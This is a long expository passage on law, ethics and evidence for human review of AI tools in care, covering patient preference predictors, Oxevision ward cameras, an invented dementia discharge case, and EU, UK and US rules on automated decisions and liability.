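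A valid advance decision to refuse a treatment binds doctors. A person can also appoint a health and welfare attorney in advance to decide on their behalf, though the attorney must still act in their best interests.

The UK Supreme Court held in *Aintree v James* (2013) that judging a patient's best interests means looking at the matter from the patient's point of view, but that the patient's wishes do not automatically decide the outcome. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), a hospital wanted to amputate the infected leg of a 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness. He lacked capacity and fiercely opposed the operation. The judge met him in hospital and refused to authorise the amputation, although the man would probably die without it. Software that ranked his options by chance of survival would have put amputation first.

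Most American states authorise a relative to decide for the patient, usually in a fixed order that begins with a spouse. The relative is generally expected to use substituted judgement, which means deciding as the patient would have decided if able, and to fall back on best interests if nobody knows what the patient would have wanted. Some states require especially strong evidence before a relative can stop life support. In England, relatives have no such automatic power, although many families assume that the "next of kin" decides.

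Much of the information these decisions require is outside any database:

| Step under the English Act | What staff need to know | Who usually knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Help the person decide | Her best time of day, and how she signals yes | Family and daily carers |
| Assess capacity | Whether her answers fit the facts of her life | The person and people who know her |
| Ask whether the decision can wait | Her chance of recovering | Clinicians, perhaps with a prediction |
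| Consider past wishes and values | What she said, wrote and did | The person, family and friends |
| Consider present wishes | What she asks for, enjoys or pulls away from | The person and daily carers |
| Compare the options | Likely outcomes and available services | Clinicians and the council, perhaps with a prediction |

An AI recommendation usually helps with the third and last rows. If staff base the whole decision on it, they skip the steps that fit the decision to this person.

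### Can anyone predict what a patient would want?

Relatives are the usual source of evidence about a patient's wishes, but they often guess wrong. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in imagined illnesses, and the people who might decide for them tried to predict their answers. The predictions were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the person who would decide, or when the two had already discussed treatment.

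In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor". Researchers would survey many people about the treatments they would want in different situations, then look for links between these preferences and characteristics such as age, sex and religion. When a patient could not decide, software would use the patient's characteristics to estimate what they would choose. Smucker and colleagues had already found in 2000 that predicting that every patient would want the most common choice was about as accurate as asking patients' chosen surrogates.

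That finding reflects the way accuracy is measured as much as the relatives' judgment. Suppose 70 of 100 patients would refuse a ventilator. A program that always predicts refusal is 70% accurate, slightly better than the relatives in the 16 studies, but it is wrong about all 30 patients who would want the ventilator. If doctors followed its predictions, those patients might die because most people would choose differently. A fair test of any predictor must report its accuracy for people with unusual wishes.

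In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed adapting a language model to a person's own writing, such as emails and social media posts, and perhaps to records of their earlier treatment choices. Doctors or relatives could then ask the model what the person would want. Earp and colleagues argued that this was technically feasible, but they did not build or test such a model.

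A study using ordinary survey questions offers some evidence that personal material improves predictions. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model answer a social survey as each person would. The model matched people's answers about 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. With only demographic details, the figure was about 71%. But a recent two-hour interview is far better material than ten years of everyday emails, and the survey covered social attitudes rather than medical decisions such as whether to accept a ventilator. A more relevant study would ask patients about treatment before major surgery, then compare how well their relatives, a demographic model and a personalised model predicted their answers.

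Some critics object that a predictor fails to respect autonomy even when its prediction is right. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compares using one to convicting someone on statistics alone, because the prediction depends on what other people want and not on the patient's own reasons. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler (2022) reply that such objections do not justify rejecting a tool that could help patients get the treatment they would have chosen. Their reply is persuasive when the alternative is a stranger's guess, but weaker for a patient who would have hated having her wishes worked out this way, an objection Jakob Mainz raised in 2023. Hospitals could meet Mainz's objection by using a predictor only for people who agreed to one while they were well.

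Personalised models based on a patient's own writing avoid some of the problem with group statistics, but their answers may not reflect the patient's authentic views. People write differently to an employer, a lover and a sister, and a man's posts at 40 may not reflect his views at 80. The model could also generate a moving explanation that the patient never gave. Relatives misremember and embellish too, but a doctor can ask a son when his father said something and what prompted it. The model should therefore show the passages its answer is based on and indicate when there is too little evidence to give one.

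Deciding for someone with dementia is harder when their present feelings conflict with their past wishes. A woman may have written at 60 that she would rather die than live in a care home, but now live in one and spend her days singing. A model trained on her old emails would reflect only her earlier views. English law requires staff to consider her present feelings as well, so the model's answer could be only one piece of evidence about her past wishes. In an American state that relies on substituted judgement, the same answer could carry much more weight, which makes errors in it more dangerous.

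Predictors might also reduce the role of families. Some patients care more about having their wife decide than about whether she guesses correctly, and a wife may find it insulting to be told that software can predict her husband's wishes better than she can. But in a 2011 review, Wendler and Rid found that making these decisions distressed at least a third of surrogates, often for months or longer. A prediction that his mother would refuse treatment might reassure a son who already thinks so, provided he can question it and nobody treats it as the decision.

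### When the daughter and the patient disagree

Relatives can correct a record that nobody else knows is wrong. They can also disagree with one another, be exhausted, stand to gain money or be causing harm themselves. Staff have to treat a relative's account as evidence and ask how the relative knows it.

Mrs Osei, an invented example, is 84 and has moderate dementia. She is in hospital with a broken wrist after her third fall this year. The hospital's discharge software gives a 78% probability that she will go to a care home and recommends one. Her daughter Grace agrees, but Mrs Osei wants to go back to her flat.

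Mrs Osei's social worker first asks what the 78% means. The developers trained the software on where earlier patients went after leaving hospital, so the figure reflects past decisions, including some that staff made because no home carer was available that week. It does not show that 78% of patients like her would have been unsafe at home.

The social worker then assesses whether Mrs Osei can make this decision. Grace has said that her mother is clearest in the morning and hears badly on the ward, so the social worker visits at ten and checks the hearing aids. Mrs Osei can describe both options and remember them. But she insists that she has never fallen, even when looking at her plaster cast, and cannot take the risk of falling into account. The social worker concludes that Mrs Osei cannot weigh the relevant information and lacks capacity for this decision.

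Grace has other information that the software lacks. All three of her mother's falls happened between two and four in the morning, on the way to the toilet, but the hospital record lists only "recurrent falls". Mrs Osei packs her bag every afternoon on the ward, and a friend from church remembers her saying, after her husband died in a care home, that she would never live in one.

Grace has her own reasons for preferring a care home. She is the person her mother rings at night, and she has to be at work by eight. This doesn't make her account of the falls less accurate, but it does mean that no plan will last if it depends on her getting up at night.

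The council can offer four care visits a day, a commode beside the bed, lights that come on when Mrs Osei gets up, and a bed sensor that alerts a paid response team. The social worker recommends trying this for four weeks. She records that she is overriding the software because the falls have a specific cause that staff may be able to deal with, Mrs Osei's past and present wishes agree, and a trial is easier to reverse than giving up the flat. If Mrs Osei keeps falling, that new evidence may change the decision.

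If the council could not provide a night response, the social worker would have to compare only the options that were available, however much Mrs Osei wanted to go home. An AI recommendation can make a shortage of services look like a fact about the patient.

If Grace still disagrees, she can ask for another meeting or mediation. The Court of Protection can decide if the dispute continues. If Grace were her mother's health and welfare attorney, she would make the decision herself. If the council thought she was acting against her mother's interests, it could ask the court to intervene. If Mrs Osei had no suitable friend or relative to consult, the council would normally have to appoint an independent advocate before arranging a long stay in a care home.

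The approach would have to change if a relative seemed to be harming Mrs Osei. Suppose a nurse noticed that she went silent whenever her son visited, and money was missing from her account. Staff should then speak to her alone, check her son's statements against other sources, and consider whether to consult him at all. As with Mr Doyle's note, the record should show who said what. It should say "Son reports that she gives money away" so that staff know to check the claim. If it says only "gives money away", the claim may end up in a risk score unchecked.

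### Children's growing say

A preference predictor makes little sense for a four-year-old, who has no settled adult values to predict. Decisions for young children therefore depend on their welfare. In England, parents usually consent to a child's treatment. A child under 16 can also consent if she understands enough about the particular treatment, a standard called Gillick competence after a 1985 court case. People aged 16 and 17 can consent for themselves.

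In England, a child who is competent to consent to treatment has less power to refuse it. A court can authorise treatment that a competent 15-year-old rejects, and can overrule parents when it judges that their choice would harm the child. American parents generally decide until a child is 18, with exceptions that vary by state, though paediatricians are encouraged to seek the child's agreement too.

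The same AI recommendation can call for different conversations as a child gets older. Suppose software recommends an insulin pump for a girl with diabetes because it predicts that the pump would improve her blood sugar. When she is six, her parents decide, but she can choose where on her body to wear it. At 11, she may explain that she would take it off for swimming and not put it back on, which is a reason to doubt the prediction. At 15, she may understand the options well enough to consent herself.

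In child protection, parents cannot simply speak for the child, because they may be the source of the danger or may be disputing that they are. The Children Act 1989 makes the child's welfare the court's paramount consideration and requires the court to consider the child's wishes and feelings in light of her age and understanding. In care cases the court usually appoints a children's guardian to represent the child's interests and report on what she wants.

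AI-written notes could weaken that voice before anyone hears it. An eight-year-old might tell her social worker, "My tummy goes funny when Dan's car comes." A summary that reads "the child reported stomach aches" would be fluent and nearly accurate, but it would omit the most important detail, that this happens when Dan's car comes. Social workers should keep children's own words in the record, along with the question that prompted them.

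### Cameras in psychiatric bedrooms

Staff on psychiatric wards check patients regularly, including at night, to make sure they are safe and breathing. Opening doors or shining torches can wake and upset patients. Oxevision, made by a British company now called LIO, is meant to help by using an infrared camera in the bedroom to track movement. It can also measure pulse and breathing without touching the patient, and its software alerts staff to activity that may be dangerous. The *Brief guide* (2025) from CQC, the regulator that inspects English care services, says that systems of this kind can record clips of up to 15 seconds, with clear or blurred images.

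Novara Media's *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* reports that around 40% of NHS trusts' mental health inpatient services use Oxevision, including on children's wards. Trusts are the public bodies that run NHS hospitals. Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry* reports that half of England's mental health trusts have used it, which could include trusts that have since stopped.

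Some patients lack capacity to decide whether to have a camera on. Others can make that decision but are detained under the Mental Health Act, which allows some treatment without consent. CQC tells its inspectors to check that staff consider detained patients' views and follow the Act's code of practice. For other patients, it looks for consent or a best interests assessment.

In practice, many patients had little choice. Under an undated template, *Ward consent process*, the system is on from admission, and a team meeting discusses any objection within 72 hours. A patient who objected on arrival could therefore spend three nights on camera before anyone decided whether the objection was reasonable.

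Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust became the best-known case because of the Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into more than 2,000 deaths of people under mental health services in Essex. The BBC's *Trust admits 'possible' misuse of monitoring system* reports that a campaigner told the inquiry in 2025 that the trust had not explicitly sought consent for Oxevision and had described it vaguely on posters. The trust replied that it had since changed its procedure. In the BBC's *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units*, a spokesperson said that staff always used Oxevision with patients' consent.

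In spring 2026, the health service ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the NHS, partly upheld a complaint from one patient, "Miss B". Novara Media reports that the ombudsman found the trust had not sought her consent, given her adequate information, kept sufficient records or turned the camera off when she asked.

Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), a summary by a group campaigning against the system, reports that the trust then paid Miss B compensation. The trust considered pausing the system but chose to continue using it with immediate controls. The camera now stays off unless a patient gives informed consent. An internal review in 2025 had already found only "limited assurance" about consent.

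The Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026) shows how differently four other trusts handled the same camera:

| Trust | Where it used Oxevision | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Health | 25 of its 26 mental health wards, including a planned June 2026 installation | Off until the patient agrees, but staff can use it in the best interests of someone who lacks capacity |
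| North East London | Now only seclusion and police-referral rooms | Bedrooms moved from no required consent to opt-in before the trust ended their use; it stays on in the remaining rooms |
| East London | Seclusion rooms only | No standard process, and no opt-out unless clinicians agree |
| South London and Maudsley | One seclusion room and a unit for one woman, until 2022 | Not sought; staff made a best interests decision for the woman |

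Staff hold patients alone in seclusion rooms when they think the patients may seriously harm others. East London argues that these patients are often too distressed for a useful conversation about consent, and that waiting could delay safety checks. This is reasonable for the first hour of an emergency, but it doesn't explain why staff could not ask again once the patient had calmed down.

North East London's experience suggests that an opt-in rule is not enough. By October 2023, its policy required staff to keep bedroom cameras off unless the patient consented or staff had identified a need. But when the trust reviewed the system in July 2025, it found little evidence that patients' consent had been fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion. It also found too little evidence of benefit, worried about harm to patients' relationships with staff, and recommended removing the cameras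 from all bedrooms. A January 2026 paper then supported keeping them in seclusion and police-referral rooms with stronger oversight.

Patients' objections go beyond privacy. *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?* reports that some patients were so frightened of being watched that they slept in the bathroom or corridor. Sophie Alderman, who had a history of serious mental illness and a fear of being spied on, took her own life in an Essex hospital in 2022 while an Oxevision camera was monitoring her room. Her mother, Tammy Smith, told the inquiry that the camera had added to Sophie's paranoia. She said there was no clear record that Sophie had understood or agreed to it.

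Families also doubt that the alerts keep patients safe. Their lawyer Nina Ali said that staff muted alerts and left another patient, Elise Sebastian, alone for nearly 30 minutes before finding her unresponsive. She said that in other cases staff relied heavily on the system, which would be automation bias. The inquiry has not yet ruled on these accounts.

The company says that unmonitored bedrooms put vulnerable patients in immediate danger. It told the inquiry of 1,774 incidents in which Oxevision had helped staff respond to patients who might otherwise have come to serious harm. Alerts may have saved some of their lives. But the count does not show how many of these patients staff would have found without the system, or how many emergencies it missed. The company's head of patient safety accepted that the platform "may not be suitable for everyone".

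Two Oxford statisticians, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, reviewed 45 papers for the Lampard Inquiry (2026) and said they knew of no randomised trial of Oxevision on mental health wards. One study compared incidents involving 31 patients in the 12 months before and after installation on a 12-bedroom unit. Assaults and the use of rapid sedation fell, but the fall in bedroom assaults could have been due to chance. The study had no comparison ward, so a change in patients or staff could also explain the results. Two of the study's researchers worked for the company that makes Oxevision.

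The financial evidence is no stronger. A company-funded analysis of ordinary adult wards assumed that Oxevision would cut one-to-one observation by 20%, but the data were compatible with anything from a 36% cut to a 13% increase. Without that assumption, the estimated savings disappeared. In a similar analysis of intensive care wards, removing the uncertain assumption reduced the estimated annual saving for an average ward from £72,000 to £1,140. A journal retracted a third economic paper in July 2026, partly because of concerns about bias and data selection.

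Donnelly and Christodoulou agreed that the savings shrink if patients refuse consent to the camera. A trust that has already counted on the savings therefore has a financial reason to keep refusals rare.

They concluded that the research gives only limited and cautious support for the system, though it does not show that the cameras fail. A trial that randomly assigned wards to use the cameras could show much more clearly whether they work. It would need to measure distress and time spent with staff as well as injuries.

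NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, published in February 2025, cites a national research review that found the evidence did not support using surveillance technology to improve safety or care, or to cut costs. Trusts may still use it, but they should always seek consent from patients with capacity, including children under 16 who are competent to decide, and never apply it to a whole ward as a blanket measure.

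If a patient lacks capacity, staff should seek consent from someone with legal authority, such as an attorney, a court-appointed deputy or a person with parental responsibility. If there is no such person, staff should make a best interests decision. If the patient regains capacity, staff have to ask for consent again. The technology should not substitute for adequate staffing, and trusts that choose to use it despite weak evidence should first run an independently evaluated trial.

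NSUN, a mental health survivors' group, called the principles vague because they call for trusts to act lawfully and ethically but don't require them to stop. East London has no standard consent process, and North East London has a rule that keeps cameras on in its seclusion rooms. Both are hard to reconcile with the principles, though emergencies may justify some exceptions.

The inquiry began a further hearing on 5 October 2026 to consider urgent recommendations. Its chair, Kate Lampard, had said she would make them if she found issues that might pose an urgent risk to patients, as Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026) reports. On 20 October, lawyers for bereaved families asked her to recommend suspending Oxevision across England, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*.

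### Sensors and family cameras at home

Monitoring at home can be much less intrusive. The Department of Health and Social Care lists sensors that switch on lights when someone gets up at night. It also links to a case study of a care home that had 84% fewer falls after installing smart lamps that detect them. Results from one home, without a comparison, cannot show how much of that drop the lamps caused, but such devices place little burden on residents.

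Sensors can also show that someone needs more care. Suppose a man with dementia says he sleeps well, but his bed sensor shows that he gets up nine times a night. The sensor data could support a request for help that the council would otherwise refuse. Lacey reports that people in the sector wanted monitoring to establish the right amount of care, not just to reduce it.

The English Act requires staff to consider whether a less restrictive option would achieve the purpose as effectively, so they have to state the purpose first. If they are worried that a man goes out at night in winter, a door sensor that works from 11pm to 6am may be enough. A tracker would also reveal where he goes all day, and a hallway camera would film his visitors. But if he loves to walk and finds his way well only in the daytime, a tracker may be far less restrictive than a locked door. A camera that shows staff only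 a stick figure is less intrusive than clear video, though the person being filmed may feel just as watched.

Families often install cameras without asking anyone. A daughter 200 miles away may want to check that her mother has got out of bed, and cameras have exposed abuse that nobody would otherwise have believed. They can also film a woman being washed, or let a controlling son watch his mother's living room all day. Lacey reports that practitioners want clearer guidance on these cameras.

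A social worker who finds a family's camera in a mother's home should first ask her, alone, whether she knows about it and wants it. If she can decide and says no, her daughter's anxiety does not override her decision. If she cannot decide, the family should still consider her best interests and any less intrusive option, such as keeping the camera out of the bedroom or using a motion sensor. The social worker should also be careful with footage offered as evidence, because three clips of falls, even if genuine, do not show how the mother managed during the other 700 hours of the month.

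Care providers have less excuse for leaving such matters vague. In Ireland, residential services will have to declare where and why they use CCTV, and review technology already in place (Michael, 2026, *Residential care services will have to declare where CCTV is being used*).

### AI in capacity and liberty decisions

According to Lacey, councils in England have not settled whether social workers should use AI transcription or summaries at all when they assess mental capacity, decide what is in someone's best interests or consider depriving them of their liberty.

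A good transcript could protect the person being assessed by showing whether the assessor explained the options clearly, asked leading questions or gave up too soon, and a judge could read it months later. A summary is riskier because the way a person answers is part of the evidence. For example, a woman asked what she would do if she fell at night might say that Joan next door would come, when Joan died four years ago. If the summary says "She would ask a neighbour for help", the woman sounds capable, and only someone who knows the street would notice the problem. Software may also misinterpret slurred speech, making a person seem less capable than they are, or leave out a long pause before a correct answer.

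Software that estimated capacity directly would raise a more basic objection. The Act forbids anyone to conclude that a person lacks capacity merely because of their age, appearance or a condition that invites unjustified assumptions. Software that relied on age and a dementia diagnosis would come very close to doing this. Even a well-calibrated estimate would describe people with similar records, but the assessor has to find out whether a particular person can make a particular decision at the time.

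Monitoring complicates decisions about liberty. In the *Cheshire West* case in 2014, the UK Supreme Court held that a person who cannot consent is deprived of liberty if they are under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, even if they seem content. In 2025, Northern Ireland's Attorney General asked the court to revisit whether such a person's apparent contentment could count as consent. Replacing hourly checks with an always-on sensor might disturb residents less at night, but it might also make their supervision more continuous under the 2014 test. The sensor's data could then become evidence for keeping the restrictions, because it will record more risky moments than a carer who looks in every hour.

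The least risky use of AI in these assessments is probably to produce a verbatim transcript with no inferences. The assessor would write down her own conclusion and reasons first, then check them against the transcript. Someone who knows the person could check facts such as whether Joan is still alive. If the person cannot agree to being recorded, the assessor should consider whether recording would help them or only save time, and should stop recording if it causes distress.

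## What law and professional rules require of human review

Several laws now require organisations to let a person review automated decisions about care. They differ in which decisions they cover and what the reviewer must be able to do. Some place the main duty on the company that makes the software, and others on the hospital, council or insurer that uses it. Professional rules place much of the duty on the reviewer.

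### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in products that already need an outside safety check before sale, such as most diagnostic software sold as a medical device. They also include systems listed in Annex III, such as those that triage emergency patients and those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare.

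Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft European Commission guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk. Software that sets an older person's hours of publicly funded home care would probably count as high-risk. A risk score for reports of child abuse is less certain to count, because it helps decide which families to investigate rather than who is eligible for a service. A note-taking tool may be exempt from the rules if it only does preparatory work and does not profile people.

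Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the companies that provide high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The amount of oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. A provider can build safeguards into the software or specify ones for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The fourth paragraph lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do:

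| Clause | What the person must be able to do | What that could mean in care |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | A nurse knows that the software does not read the medicines chart |
| 4(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | A radiologist knows that a suggested rating can sway her own |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | A social worker knows that "78%" predicts where a patient will go, not whether she would be safe at home |
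| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An assessor can change the hours of care as well as the answers behind them |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | A ward can switch off a faulty alert and return to routine checks |

Clause 4(d) is the most useful to staff. A tool like Australia's, which sets funding levels that assessors cannot reject, would be hard to reconcile with it, although every clause in the list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Clause 4(b) is much weaker, because people can know about automation bias and still follow bad advice, as physicians trained in AI did in Pakistan.

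An undated forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, argues that more accurate systems are harder to supervise because people trust them more, and that Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses such problems. The claim that Article 14 does not acknowledge them is too strong, since clause 4(b) names over-reliance, but the Act does not say how an organisation should prevent it.

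The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not specify how much time reviewers need, but a hospital that gave a nurse 60 outputs and no time to check them would struggle to show that it had supported her.

Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must also assess a listed system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that this assessment has to cover how people will oversee the system. A person significantly affected by a decision based on a listed system's output can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role in it.

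None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. National Law Review confirms that the later date covers medical devices.

If a company puts an X-ray program on the market for private clinics before August 2028, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems put on the market before then for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change. The Commission can also limit particular requirements where product safety law already gives equivalent protection, so the final duties for medical devices may be lighter than those in Article 14.

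The same regulation softened a duty that already applied to all AI systems, including note-taking tools that are not high-risk. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

Even when Article 14 applies, inspectors will have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which take few resources but may miss the problem, with experiments, which take many resources and are specific to one setting. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but finding out whether staff would press it requires a test like the intensive care simulation, which included some unsafe recommendations among the safe ones. The Act sets no minimum share of errors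 that staff must catch.

### Decisions by software alone, and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

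Where the decision rests on a contract or consent, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. European data protection regulators say in their guidance that a token check does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the customer using the score "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had supplied a poor score to a lender, which then refused the applicant a loan. The court rejected the argument that only the lender had made a decision, because that would have left the applicant without effective protection. The lender could not explain the score, and SCHUFA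 would not have been responsible for the refusal.

The case was about credit, but the reasoning could apply to care. Suppose a company sells a hospital a score for deciding which patients get rehabilitation, and staff nearly always follow it. A patient could argue that the score was the real decision, even though a therapist signed the form. A very low override rate would be relevant but not conclusive evidence. Records showing that staff approved each score within seconds would make the argument much stronger.

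The court added in 2025 that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit it to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. Idaho's refusal to disclose its budget formula would therefore have been much harder to defend in Europe.

### Meaningful involvement in UK law

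The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK with new rules, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

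The Act made solely automated decisions easier in general but kept tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, including health data. For these, an organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. It must also tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

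Under these limits, a council whose manager approves software-generated cuts to home care without reading them may be acting unlawfully, because it is probably making solely automated decisions, mostly with health data. The council could fix this by giving the manager enough time and information to judge each case. Asking her to type a sentence before she clicks "approve" could hide the problem, so a regulator would need to check how she works as well as the form.

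In *R (KM) v Cambridgeshire County Council* (2012), the UK Supreme Court accepted that a council could start from a formula when setting a disabled man's care budget, but said it then had to cost the services he needed in reasonable detail. This requirement protects people whose needs fit the formula badly, and it applies whether or not the formula uses machine learning.

### Guidance and inspection in England

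On 20 November 2026 the government published its first guidance on AI covering both children's and adults' social care. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) sets out the position of that department and the Department of Health and Social Care. It applies to England and is aimed mainly at councils, with a separate quick guide for practitioners. It is non-statutory, so it creates no new legal duty to review AI recommendations, but existing duties still apply.

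The Department of Health and Social Care's announcement *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) lists governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight among the guidance's principles. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children and families, says in the announcement that professional judgement should stay central and that organisations must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting AI. This rightly places part of the burden on employers.

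The same announcement promotes AI with figures from Swindon's pilot. The time to write up an assessment under the Care Act fell from 4 hours to 1.5, and the assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes to 30. Saving time on the write-up is an obvious gain if the record is as good, but the shorter conversation may be a loss, because that is when a social worker learns what the software would miss. The announcement includes nothing on whether people felt heard or whether the shorter assessments were as accurate.

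The Department of Health and Social Care told adult care providers in September that a member of care staff must review any AI-written care plan for accuracy. It acknowledged little evidence that generative AI can produce truly personalised plans. A reviewer should therefore check whether the plan suits the person as well as whether its facts are right.

Inspectors can enforce some of these expectations. The regulator CQC tells providers in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* (2026) that AI may enhance human decision-making but not replace it. Providers must monitor AI's outputs continuously, train the staff who use it, tell people about its role, and have a way to investigate when something goes wrong. They should also offer a non-digital route to care for anyone who needs one.

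CQC applies existing regulations on safe care, consent, dignity, person-centred care and good governance whether or not a provider uses AI. It does not approve AI products. An inspector could, for instance, treat an ignored fall alarm as a failure of safe care without judging the quality of the sensor's algorithm. Ofsted, rather than CQC, inspects most children's social care.

VODG, which represents voluntary organisations that support disabled people, reads CQC's statement as confirming that adult social care has no separate framework for regulating AI. This avoids a second set of rules, but managers have to work out what "good governance" means for a chatbot. Lepone (2026) reports in *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* that a charity has called for more support for providers. Scotland's approach is similar to England's. The Scottish Government's *Interim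 Guidance on the use of AI in health and social care* (2026) summarises existing laws and principles.

Professional rules place more of the burden on individuals. In slides for Social Work England, the profession's regulator, Blackmore (2026) says that social workers are responsible for the accuracy of their records and for how they use AI. But Blackmore also reports that 86% of social workers who graduated in the past five years had no specific preparation for using AI in practice.

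### American rules on software and insurance denials

In the United States, whether software needs checking by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depends partly on whether clinicians can review its recommendations. Since 2016, federal law has excluded decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must display or analyse medical information, but not analyse medical images or signals. It must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation.

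The exemption is based on the idea that a clinician who can check a recommendation acts as the safeguard. If she cannot check it, someone has to check the software before it reaches her. X-ray software analyses images, so it is a device however well it explains its recommendations. An app that advises patients or family carers directly does not qualify for the exemption either, because its users are not health professionals.

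Under the FDA's January 2026 guidance, software should explain its purpose, its inputs, how it reached its recommendation and how well developers have validated it, so that a clinician can review the recommendation independently. The FDA does not expect a clinician to manage this review in an emergency, so software for time-critical decisions generally remains a medical device. The guidance is more permissive than the 2022 version about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

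The weakness of this test is that it measures what software enables clinicians to do, regardless of what they actually do. CORA, the dermatology system, displayed the passages behind each answer, yet physicians often accepted wrong answers when a citation seemed to support them. A company acting in good faith could meet the FDA's condition with explanations that make its software's errors more persuasive.

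A separate California law, the Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), has applied since January 2025 to health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may deny, delay or change care on those grounds. That person must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The insurer may not base the decision solely on data about a group.

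The duty to consider individual circumstances matters because a reviewer can sign a decision very quickly. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine procedures and did not stop patients from getting care. A doctor cannot consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so this process would be hard to defend under SB 1120 if it were used to decide medical necessity.

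SB 1120 does not cover Medicare Advantage plans, for which a UnitedHealth subsidiary used nH Predict. Federal rules for those plans also require decisions to be based on the individual patient, and they require a qualified professional to review denials made on medical grounds. Neither SB 1120 nor the federal rules directly ban productivity targets that discourage reviewers from disagreeing.

Laws that protect clinicians who reject AI are less developed. After the veto of AB 2575, California nurses can still rely on an older law that bars health facilities from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care. That law helps a nurse who reports a dangerous alert, but it is less clear that overriding the alert counts as a complaint.

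Texas's "safe harbor" law is a better model, although lawmakers did not write it for AI. A nurse can invoke it when she believes in good faith that a requested task would breach her duty to a patient. Colleagues then review the request, and the law protects her from retaliation and from losing her licence over it. The law could cover an order to follow a sepsis protocol that would harm a patient with failing kidneys. Since 2025, Texas has also required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates, but it does not require employers to give them time to do so.

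### Liability for following or rejecting advice

A patient who sues for negligence usually has to show that a clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm. In England, care meets the standard if a responsible body of professionals would accept it and it stands up to logical scrutiny. In the United States, the standard is broadly what a reasonable professional would have done. Neither country has a general rule that following an AI recommendation is a defence or that rejecting one is negligent.

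*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) examines how a doctor's liability depends on whether she follows an AI recommendation and whether it matches standard care. If the standard dose of a drug is 10 mg and software recommends 50 mg for a particular patient, a doctor who gives 10 mg is probably safe from liability even if 50 mg would have worked better. If she gives 50 mg and the patient is harmed, she may be liable for departing from standard care. Price and colleagues concluded that the law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes much of its potential benefit.

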